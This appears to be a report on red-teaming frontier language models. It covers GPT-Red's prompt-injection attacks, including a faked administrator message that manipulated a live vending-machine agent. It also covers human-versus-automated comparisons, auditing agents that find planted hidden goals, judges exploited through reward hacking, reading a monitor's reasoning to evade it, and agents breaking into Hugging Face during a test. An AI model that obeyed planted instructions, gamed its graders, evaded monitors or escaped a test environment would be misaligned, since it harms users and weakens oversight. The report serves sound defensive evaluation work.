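Training scenarios are artificial, so OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working business, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. The agent talks to customers on Slack, orders stock and sets prices. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

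GPT-Red achieved all three on the live machine, using a message faked to look as if it came from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested. This is better evidence than another simulation, because differences between the real agent and the practice version could have made the attack fail. But the practice version closely matched the real one, and an outside criminal would have had to build something similar or experiment on the live machine, where somebody might notice.

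In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios that neither had trained on. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks that worked.

### Did people have the same chance?

OpenAI reports that, in a copy of Gray Swan's public prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

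However, GPT-Red and the people in the competition had different feedback. GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1 with a tool that can return the agent's full behaviour, the probabilities of its words and the opinions of judge models. People in the competition saw how the agent responded but received a verdict only when they submitted an attack. They also had less time with GPT-5.1, which, according to Dziemian and colleagues, joined only for the last wave and received fewer attempts than any other model.

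The 13 per cent figure is hard to interpret. In the original competition, people beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 35 per cent of scenarios, the lowest share for any model, so as a group they must have beaten GPT-5.1 in far more than 13 per cent. The figure looks more like the average success rate of individual human attacks. OpenAI's paper fits this reading, since it calls the measure an average success rate and explains that the company took scenarios containing a human-written attack, removed the attack and had the models write a new one. If so, the comparison is between one person's attack, perhaps written for a different model, and an attack found by repeated search on the model being tested.

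GPT-5.5's results on the same scenarios show how much it helps an attacker to test drafts. When it wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the human attacks. When it could test drafts on GPT-5.1, it did much better, and GPT-Red, which had special training as well as the same tool, did better still. Part of the gap between 13 and 84 per cent therefore comes from access to GPT-5.1, which people might also have used to improve their attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would never try.

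Comparisons of human and automated red-teaming often apply different rules to each. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a contest in which human entrants had to make the agent carry out the malicious task and still complete the user's original one, while the study's automated attacks only had to achieve the malicious task. A fair comparison would need to give both the same target, number of queries, feedback and definition of success.

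The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with equal tools may matter more to a developer. It is good evidence that the training worked, and GPT-Red can attack every new version of a model without the developer having to recruit 464 competitors.

### What GPT-5.6 learned from the attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training material. While training GPT-5.6, OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks in with ordinary tasks and rewarded the model for ignoring the planted instructions. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper and GPT-5.3 according to its announcement. GPT-5.1 predates both, so it is the natural model to compare against.

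GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of one family of elaborate attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it released, fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks in the user's own message meant to override instructions from the company running the service. It found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

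The 0.05 per cent figure applies only to direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the August update to the model's system card showed higher failure rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. These indirect attacks are the greatest threat to an agent's user.

OpenAI's own harder tests show a similar difference. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each type of task and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks in these tests, depending on the set. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4 per cent of GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, and none of the earlier human attacks did.

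All these figures concern prompt injection, which made up most of GPT-Red's training. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and reports spending over 700,000 GPU-hours on it. That number does not measure how many different ideas the search tried.

### Why the attacker's identity matters

OpenAI continued the same approach with GPT-6 Astra. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections from GPT-Red's automated tests, up from 96.23 per cent, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is about an eighteenfold drop in failures. Astra also resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections.

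But these results are weak evidence of how well a model would resist any other attacker. A model can resist GPT-Red's attacks because it has learned to ignore planted instructions in general, or because it has learned to recognise patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks. Either would lead to a score close to 100 per cent, so the score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

As Dziemian and colleagues point out, *The Attacker Moves Second* found that attacks adapted to a defence could easily get past defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero. Those earlier results may have been accurate, but only for attackers who did not know about the defence or did not adjust to it.

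Averaging makes Astra's results look even better. OpenAI computes the 99.79 per cent figure across all queries to the model, so each failed early draft of an attack counts as a success for the defence, even though a real attacker can discard those drafts and keep the one that works.

Testing a model against a held-out attacker, whose attacks the developer never used in training, gives more information than testing it against the attacker used in training. If Astra had only learned to resist GPT-Red's usual attacks, it should do worse against an attacker that uses different ones. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks on biological, violent and cyber subjects, half of them written by a held-out attacker, and reports that Astra refused at a high rate across the set. The test used the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the released product.

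This test supports the view that the training generalises, but its comparison of Astra with older models is unfair. The attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were to be expected, as OpenAI says. Astra might have done better simply because nobody had designed the prompts around its weaknesses.

For that reason, the most informative of OpenAI's internal tests uses adaptive attackers, which can probe Astra over several turns and change their approach based on its answers. OpenAI held these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt the attacker makes. It did better than earlier models, which OpenAI calls "promising evidence of robustness generalization".

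An automated attacker held out of training may still share blind spots with the attacker used in training if the same company built both. The two may start from related models, train on similar scenarios and be scored by the same kind of judge. Attackers built outside the company are less likely to have the same gaps.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind automates the search for attacks on an agent that can read and send email. The attacker places a message in the user's inbox to make the agent send out private details from the user's earlier conversation. Several search methods generate candidate messages, measure how close each one comes to making the agent send the details, and improve the best. The team develops the attacks on some invented conversations and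 tests them on others, so a successful attack has to work without knowledge of what the user said.

Some defences held up well against fixed attacks but failed when the search could adapt to them. The team also used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI groups this work with earlier efforts that either relied on prompted attackers or trained attackers for narrow goals in a few settings. However, testing a single narrow, well-defined scenario makes it easier to see which defence failed and why.

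Dziemian and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of a frontier model with Shade, an attacker from an outside company, Gray Swan. A developer that uses an outside attacker gives up some control over the test, but it can test its model against a system that its own staff did not build.

Anthropic's published work has concentrated on auditing agents, programs that look for unwanted behaviour in a model without necessarily imitating a criminal. "Auditing" here has little to do with checking a company against a standard. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic tested three such agents on models in which researchers had planted a fault, so they knew what the agents should find.

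The first agent runs open-ended investigations. It talks to the model, analyses data and uses tools that examine the inside of the network, then reports possible problems. It identified the hidden goal of a specially trained model in 13 per cent of runs. When another program pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The second agent receives a description of a suspected behaviour and writes a test for it. The third holds many varied conversations with the model and picks out the strange ones. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

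Anthropic later released a similar tool, Petri, for anyone to use. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user in a conversation with the model being tested and makes up the results of any tools that model calls. A judge model scores the transcript for problems such as deception or flattery. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 of these descriptions on 14 models.

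Auditing agents can find problems that an attacker with a fixed goal would miss, because nobody has to specify the failure in advance. Their findings are harder to verify, however, since deciding whether an answer was deceptive takes judgement, while a program can check whether a file left an account. When an agent finds nothing, its 7-in-10 record on planted faults is only a rough guide to whether it missed something, because natural faults may be subtler.

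### Where automation goes wrong

Every automated attacker depends on the judge that scores its attacks. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning will learn to exploit a weakness in the judge as readily as one in the target, because both earn the same reward. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem, and it was still unsolved two years later. In one of GPT-Red's simpler training tasks, the target model was told to avoid certain symbols. An attacker discovered that asking for a reply in Chinese made the checking program record a violation. OpenAI says that its attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this.

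Judges can err in both directions. Counting a failed attack as a success makes the target look weaker than it is and wastes training on a problem that doesn't exist. Counting a successful attack as a failure is worse for safety, because a real weakness is missed and people are unlikely to look for it, since they can't check millions of reported failures by hand. Reported successes are easier to check when there are few of them. When OpenAI replayed the old human attacks on GPT-5.6, the judge reported one success, which a human check showed to be a grading error.

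Threat models limit automated tests too. GPT-Red changes one tool result or a small group of files, and OpenAI chooses both where it makes the change and what goal it pursues. It would not discover that two harmless-looking emails become dangerous together, or that the agent trusts a source its designers forgot about, though a human tester with freedom to explore might. Other simplifications make the tests harsher than real use, because GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the models it attacks lack some of the finished product's protections. These errors don't cancel out, since they affect different kinds of attack.

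Long conversations have been a weak point for years. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that developers tested their defences mainly on single messages, and that expert human testers could beat those defences over several turns. Few automated attacks at the time took several turns. The Astra tests show that automated attackers can now hold conversations, but OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training in multi-turn attacks, jailbreaks and attacks that involve images.

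GPT-Red can produce a picture with a hidden instruction, and it has made a convincing fake receipt. But a model that resists attacks in text may not resist attacks in pictures. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 1.1 per cent of attempts when it worked from screenshots and in 0.6 per cent when it used ordinary tools. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 16.2 and 8.9 per cent. A developer whose automated attacker mostly writes text may therefore have tested its agents least on screenshots, where human attackers succeeded more often.

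## How rate limits, time and cost bound what a test can show

A developer can run an automated attacker against its own model for as long as it can spare the computing power. Outside testers usually have a fixed number of days and access that the developer controls, which limits how many attacks they can try. This limit hardly matters if they find a flaw, but it largely determines how much anyone can conclude from a test that finds none.

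### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one attempt in a hundred exposes a flaw, 50 attempts find it about 40 per cent of the time and 300 attempts about 95 per cent of the time.

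A tester who has seen n failures and no successes can use the same formula to work out how large the success rate p might still be. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/n. This bound is about 1 per cent after 300 failures and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

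Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no outcome depends on another. Red-teaming usually breaks both assumptions. Testers often try many small variations on one idea, which all fail if the idea is hopeless. In the extreme case where each set of ten variations succeeds or fails together, 3,000 attempts amount to 300 separate trials, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Weaknesses also cluster in certain scenarios, as those of Claude Opus 4.5 did in the Gray Swan competition.

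Attackers who learn from their failures cause a different problem, because their chance of success, p, changes as they go. An attacker might spend 300 attempts working out what a classifier blocks, with no chance of success, and then have a one-in-twenty chance on each later attempt. A tester who followed the same path and stopped at 300 would report a rate below 1 per cent. That would be correct for those 300 attempts, but the next hundred would almost certainly include a success.

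The formulas work best when a program draws attacks at random from a fixed pool. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Their 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

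Tests of 1,000 random combinations on each model, drawn from a pool of 100 million, found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the combinations in the pool are universal jailbreaks for either of the last two models. This bound depends on the number of random draws, not on the size of the pool. A smaller test could easily have missed real weaknesses. A test of 43 random combinations would have found no universal jailbreaks for Gemini about 46 per cent of the time.

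Experts then assembled 500 combinations from the same techniques. For Grok, 385 (77 per cent) were universal, and for Gemini, 231 (46 per cent), compared with 6.3 and 1.8 per cent for random search. The models were the same, so p depended heavily on who chose the attacks. The experts kept returning to a small set of effective techniques, so the 385 combinations do not represent 385 separate weaknesses. With these combinations, the experts also found nothing on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, so their bound does not apply to an attacker who adapts.

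### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives four outside testers one shared endpoint, the address their programs send requests to, with a limit of 60 requests a minute. That allows 86,400 requests a day, or 21,600 per tester if they share equally. An attack on an agent takes many requests because the agent reads files and calls tools one step at a time. If each attempt takes 50 requests, each tester can make 432 attempts a day, or 2,160 in five days.

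The table shows what one tester could do in those five days. The third column gives the chance of finding a flaw that appears in one attempt in a thousand (p = 0.001).

| How the tester uses the five days | Attempts | Chance of finding the flaw | A clean result rules out rates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario, day and night | 2,160 | 88% | 0.14% |
| One scenario, eight hours a day | 720 | 51% | 0.4% |
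| One scenario, day and night, 500 requests per attempt | 216 | 19% | 1.4% |
| 50 scenarios, day and night | 43 in each | 4% in any one scenario | 7% in each |

The reassuring result in the first row covers a single scenario, and few testers care about only one. A tester who wants to know whether an agent will, for example, leak files, delete data or make payments has to divide the attempts among those scenarios. If the flaw affects only one of the 50 scenarios, the test will probably miss it. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 per cent in every scenario would take 150,000 attempts, or 347 days at this rate.

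If each request uses 10,000 tokens (the pieces of text companies usually bill by) and a million tokens cost $5, the five-day test would cost $5,400 and the 150,000 attempts would cost $375,000.

The third row is there because testers may have good reason to make fewer, longer attempts. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An agent that gets only 50 requests may fail at a task it could complete with 500. Under a fixed rate limit, a tester has to choose between giving each attempt enough requests for a fair chance of success and making enough attempts to catch a rare failure.

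Criminals also face limits, because they use ordinary accounts that the developer can ban, but there may be many of them and they have no deadline. Suppose 1,000 people each make 20 attempts a day on the released product. At a success rate of 0.14 per cent, the highest rate consistent with the best clean result in the table, they would succeed about 28 times a day. A single success may be enough if it is a universal jailbreak and somebody shares it.

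### What testers actually get

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often get a single rate-limited endpoint shared with other testers, like the one in the example. They soon reach its cap and can't run large or thorough evaluations before the model comes out. Some testers told Axios that they now had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios does not name these testers or give the size of any cap.

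For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked developers about the access they gave outside evaluators. In answers from late 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI said these evaluators had higher quotas than the public or business customers but still faced explicit caps, such as on requests per minute or tokens per day. DeepMind added that it adjusted the quota to each partner and type of test. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported no limits on rate or volume. The index's entries on outside testing for OpenAI and Anthropic contain nothing about query limits.

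In the same survey, developers were asked for the longest continuous access that any evaluator had before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks, DeepMind three to five, and xAI more than five. These figures are self-reported, and each describes the evaluator with the longest access rather than a typical one.

The blogger miclchen collected published access periods for particular models in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude helped with the collection and miclchen checked only some of the entries, so individual ones may be wrong. The table gives a selection, with a final row from the GPT-5.6 system card.

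| Model | Tester | Published period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | A week or less | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
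| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Four private organisations | Over a month | OpenAI |

Only the last of these periods is longer than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice gives as appropriate for most such work. The table does not show a steady decline. UK AISI's time with Claude models fell from about a week to three working days, but METR had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5 half a year earlier. The testers also had different tasks. The four organisations in the last row were looking for universal jailbreaks, whereas METR measures what models can do unaided.

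Even an accurately reported test period can overstate the time spent testing, because testers also have to get their tools working with the new model and write up their findings. CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop.

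### Why developers limit access

Computing capacity is part of the reason for the limits. Every request from a tester runs on processors that the company could use to train models or serve customers, and thorough tests now need many requests. Some evaluations use hundreds of millions of tokens, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping*. Four testers running such evaluations at once on a new model could put a noticeable load on a company that has not yet set up all its machines for the launch.

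Developers also have security reasons for caution. A connection to an unreleased model, perhaps with weaker safeguards than the public version, would be valuable to a thief or a competitor, and high traffic makes misuse harder to spot. Agents can also cause damage during a test, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI then imposed strict controls on training and evaluations and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards. A cap on requests gives the people monitoring a test less to review, though it does not by itself stop an agent from escaping.

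Release dates probably explain most of the short testing windows. The final version of a model may not be ready until shortly before launch, and each week of delay reduces the developer's revenue and its lead over rivals. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Anthropic described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training, partly because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before its release. Testing then would also ease the time pressure, but the testers would be examining an earlier version of the model.

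These reasons are legitimate, but the developer alone decides how much weight to give them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks were all "downstream" of companies providing their models voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. A tester who depends on that goodwill may find it hard to publish a complaint about a rate limit. Stating the limit in the report is easier, and it lets readers work out for themselves how much the test could show.

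More generous access would not remove every cost. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious software flaws that nobody has published. His team would have to buy information about those flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. Ten flaws would cost more than the largest test in the worked example.

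### Success within a stated number of attempts

Testers can show how much effort an attack took by reporting the success rate together with the number of attempts allowed. In Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the success rate was 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts at a scenario, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also plots the chances of success for one attempt and for ten.

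These extra points help show what a more patient attacker could achieve. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, the detection formula would imply a success rate per attempt of about 0.6 per cent for Astra and 2.1 per cent for Sol. An attacker with 100 attempts would then beat Astra in about 45 per cent of scenarios and Sol in about 88 per cent. At the other extreme, attacks might succeed every time in 8.5 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest, in which case 100 attempts would achieve no more than one.

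The two possibilities produce different curves. In the first, the rate within 15 attempts is about 14 times the rate for one attempt, while in the second the two rates are equal. Real results will fall somewhere between, and a reader who sees only the 15-attempt figure can't tell where. OpenAI plots the same kind of curve for its own multi-turn attacks on Astra.

A budget of 15 attempts is small. The competition's entrants averaged over 300 per scenario against Claude Opus 4.5, and even the tightly limited test in the worked example allows 43. Gray Swan's figure is also for existing attacks, so someone writing new ones for Astra might succeed more often. The figure is a good way to compare two models, and Astra clearly did better than Sol, but it does not set an upper limit on what a determined attacker could do.

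### Hours and dollars to a universal jailbreak

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort, because one attempt can take a day of careful work and another a second to copy from a website. The UK AI Security Institute instead reports how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. On the older model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, which then worked on 98 per cent of harmful biological requests. On the newer one, an expert needed a new attack and more than seven hours, about forty times as long. The new attack worked on 89 per cent of requests.

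The time needed to break safeguards varies greatly with the subject and the type of model. The institute needed five hours to break one model's biological safeguards but ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. An open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. A developer that quotes only its best figure, usually the one for biology, therefore makes its other safeguards look stronger than they are.

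Each of these figures seems to come from a single search, and luck affects how long a search takes. Suppose two models are equally hard to break and the chance of success stays the same from minute to minute. The second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in one case in 43, and at least ten times as long in one case in 11. The forty-fold difference is unlikely to be luck, particularly as the older model was broken through a known weakness. But a difference between six and seven hours would not show that either model was harder to break.

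The more recent results are still measured in hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives a time of six hours for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and that the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. These results do not show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025, because the seven-hour result was for biology, the institute could see how the safeguards were judging its attacks in the GPT-5.6 tests, and its experts have had more practice.

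These results seem to conflict with those of Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 combinations. Several things could explain this. OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported before the model went on sale, and FAR.AI tested the public version without being able to see its safeguards. FAR.AI also used only fixed attacks, whereas UK AISI's experts could adapt theirs. UK AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks even after the fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol probably resists common, ready-made attacks much better than it resists skilled, persistent attackers.

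The 3/n rule has an equivalent for hours. If an expert searches for t hours without success, and the chance of success per hour is constant, the result rules out jailbreaks that would take less than about t/3 hours to find on average. Three eight-hour days without success therefore rule out average search times below about eight hours, which is barely enough to distinguish the model from those that UK AISI broke in six or seven hours. The result would be weaker evidence if the tester were less skilled than UK AISI's staff.

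FAR.AI reports that random search cost an average of $58 for each universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and $278 for each one of Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models for which it found none, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000. This is a statistical lower bound, like the one for hours, and Timm and colleagues correct it for redundant attacks in the pool. The true cost could be far higher, or the pool might contain no universal jailbreak.

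The dollar amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and uses it without much skill. They are most useful for comparing models, though even that depends on how a successful attack is defined. FAR.AI's announcement describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but under the technical report's definition it had to work in only one. The experts found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

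### Using a small budget well

Testers who can't get more attempts can still waste fewer of them. In most tests, evaluators fix the number of runs per task in advance, so they keep repeating tasks whose results are already clear and have too few runs to settle the difficult ones. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* for sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks the results along the way and stops when there are enough.

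UK AISI has released a free program called optstop that can end a test early. During a test, it tracks the range in which a model's true success rate probably lies, for each task and for groups of tasks. It stops sampling when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned length. The program records the reason for each decision, and an evaluator can first run it on old data or alongside a normal test to see how much testing it would have saved.

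*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the program, reports that the program cut 57 to 97 per cent of the planned runs in a test of 200 tasks with ten repeats each. This held across nine settings, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full test.

In the worked example, suppose attacks succeed so often in 20 of the 50 scenarios that ten attempts at each are enough to establish the weakness. Stopping there frees 660 attempts. Sharing them among the other 30 scenarios raises the number in each from 43 to 65, and the lowest success rate that a clean result can rule out falls from about 7 to 4.6 per cent. This is a useful gain that requires no extra access, but it is still far from 0.1 per cent.

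Red-teamers will probably save less than 97 per cent, because UK AISI tested the program on public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing, not on attacks. When a model succeeds very rarely, one success may be what the testers are looking for, so optstop requires more data once the estimated rate falls below 1 per cent. Attacks on the best-defended models often succeed that rarely. The program also needs tasks in random order, whereas a human attacker chooses each attempt based on the last. It is therefore better suited to replaying a fixed collection, such as Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, than to an open-ended search for a new jailbreak.

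## The model versions and tools given to outside testers

How much a tester learns from each attempt depends on which version of the model the developer supplies and how much of its workings the tester can see. Someone attacking a public product may learn only that a request failed. With more access, a tester could tell whether the model refused, a classifier blocked the answer, or the model didn't know enough to help.

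### From the public product to the model's internals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how much of the model a tester can see and change. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, or limited ways to change them. White-box access gives a full view of the internals and full control over them.

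| Access | Class | Question it helps a tester answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | No access before release | What can an ordinary user get out of it? |
| Early checkpoint | Black-box | Is a dangerous ability emerging while there is time to act? |
| Helpful-only model | Black-box | What could someone do after getting past the refusals? |
| Classifiers switched off one at a time | Black-box | Which layer stopped the attack? |
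| Chain of thought | Black-box | Did the model lack the skill, refuse or hold back? |
| Classifier responses | Grey-box | What did the filter make of this attempt? |
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | How likely is an answer that has not yet appeared? |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's data | Grey-box | What could further training bring out? |
| Internal activations | Grey-box to read, white-box to change | Is there something in the network that its answers don't reveal? |

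Black-box testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, but they may still have access that no customer has. For example, they may test a helpful-only model with every classifier turned off.

Switching classifiers off one at a time can expose a weakness that the complete product hides. Suppose an attack fails against the full system but works once the developer turns off the output classifier. The tester then knows that the attack gets past the refusal training and the input classifier, and that only the output classifier was stopping it.

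A model's chain of thought can reveal deliberate underperformance. It can also show whether an agent couldn't complete a hacking exercise or refused to, even when the final answer would look much the same. But a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

Log-probabilities let testers detect rare answers with fewer attempts. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose a model must answer a question with "yes" or "no" and gives the dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous one. With log-probabilities, a single request returns a value of about −9.2 for that answer, which is the natural logarithm of 1 in 10,000. This is less useful for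 long answers, because harmful advice can be worded in countless ways and the tester would have to add up the probabilities of them all. If the model reasons before answering, the probability also changes with each chain of thought.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. It shows what capabilities could be brought out by the owner of an open-weight model or by a customer allowed to retrain a closed one. The tester has to keep the knowledge being tested out of the examples, or the model may repeat what it has just learned.

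Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple detector on them to look for signs that a model is concealing an ability. White-box testers can also alter activations and use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the network would change the output. Gradients can guide an automated search for attacks. Most of the evidence that white-box access helps testers comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model, though they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

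Developers have reasons to limit testers' access, since a tester can infer some of a model's dimensions from log-probabilities and might reconstruct parts of the model from gradients. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers run selected operations there, or by having testers work on site. That seems right for log-probabilities and classifier responses, but it is less certain for white-box access because there is so little experience with it on closed models.

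Extra access of one kind doesn't always make up for a lack of another. Log-probabilities can partly offset a short testing window, but extensive documentation can't, because testers need time to read it. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, is very hard to find by questioning the model, even with complete information about the training data.

In 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* called for helpful-only models, the ability to fine-tune models and turn safeguards on and off, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. Because final versions arrive so late, the institute was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar to the one due for release, but it had no settled way to judge whether a proxy was similar enough.

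### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was building against biological misuse. The work continued past the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute's team included biosecurity specialists and people who knew how to attack AI systems, and it tried to find universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the team received:

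- prototypes of safeguards that the public had not seen;
- helpful-only versions of the models;
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the chain of thought of the monitor models that check conversations for violations;
- the option of having particular safeguards switched off, including the system that bans accounts.

Testers knew from the policy guidance which answers OpenAI meant to block, so they didn't have to spend days extracting material it was willing to release. The monitor's chain of thought was probably more valuable. The monitor is a language model that reasons about whether a conversation breaks the rules, and a tester who can read this reasoning can see which part of an attack revealed it and change that part. Turning off the bans let the team keep testing after attempts that would have gotten an ordinary user banned.

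UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with UK AISI attacking a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it, and UK AISI attacking again. Their technical staff met roughly once a week, usually when a problem came up, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular findings.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained parts of its classifiers. The institute also used manual and automated attacks to find a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitoring, which OpenAI then used to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

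OpenAI says the end-to-end tests, in which the team attacked the complete product, were especially useful. These tests exposed errors in how OpenAI had connected the product's parts, which let harmful material enter or leave without any moderation system checking it. A tester working only on the classifiers would have missed these errors because the material never reached the classifiers.

By the end of testing, UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only by using sophisticated techniques and after triggering many moderation flags. UK AISI concluded that OpenAI would probably notice and eventually ban a real attacker who did the same.

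That conclusion is plausible, but it is a prediction, since the bans were off during the testing. How reassuring it is depends on how many flags an attack sets off and how many an account can get before it is banned, and OpenAI gives neither number. If developing a jailbreak sets off 500 flags and an account is banned after ten, the attacker needs 50 accounts. This would stop most people working alone, but a criminal group that buys stolen accounts in bulk might consider it a small expense. An attacker who learned a finished jailbreak from someone else might set off very few flags.

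### CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic's classifiers

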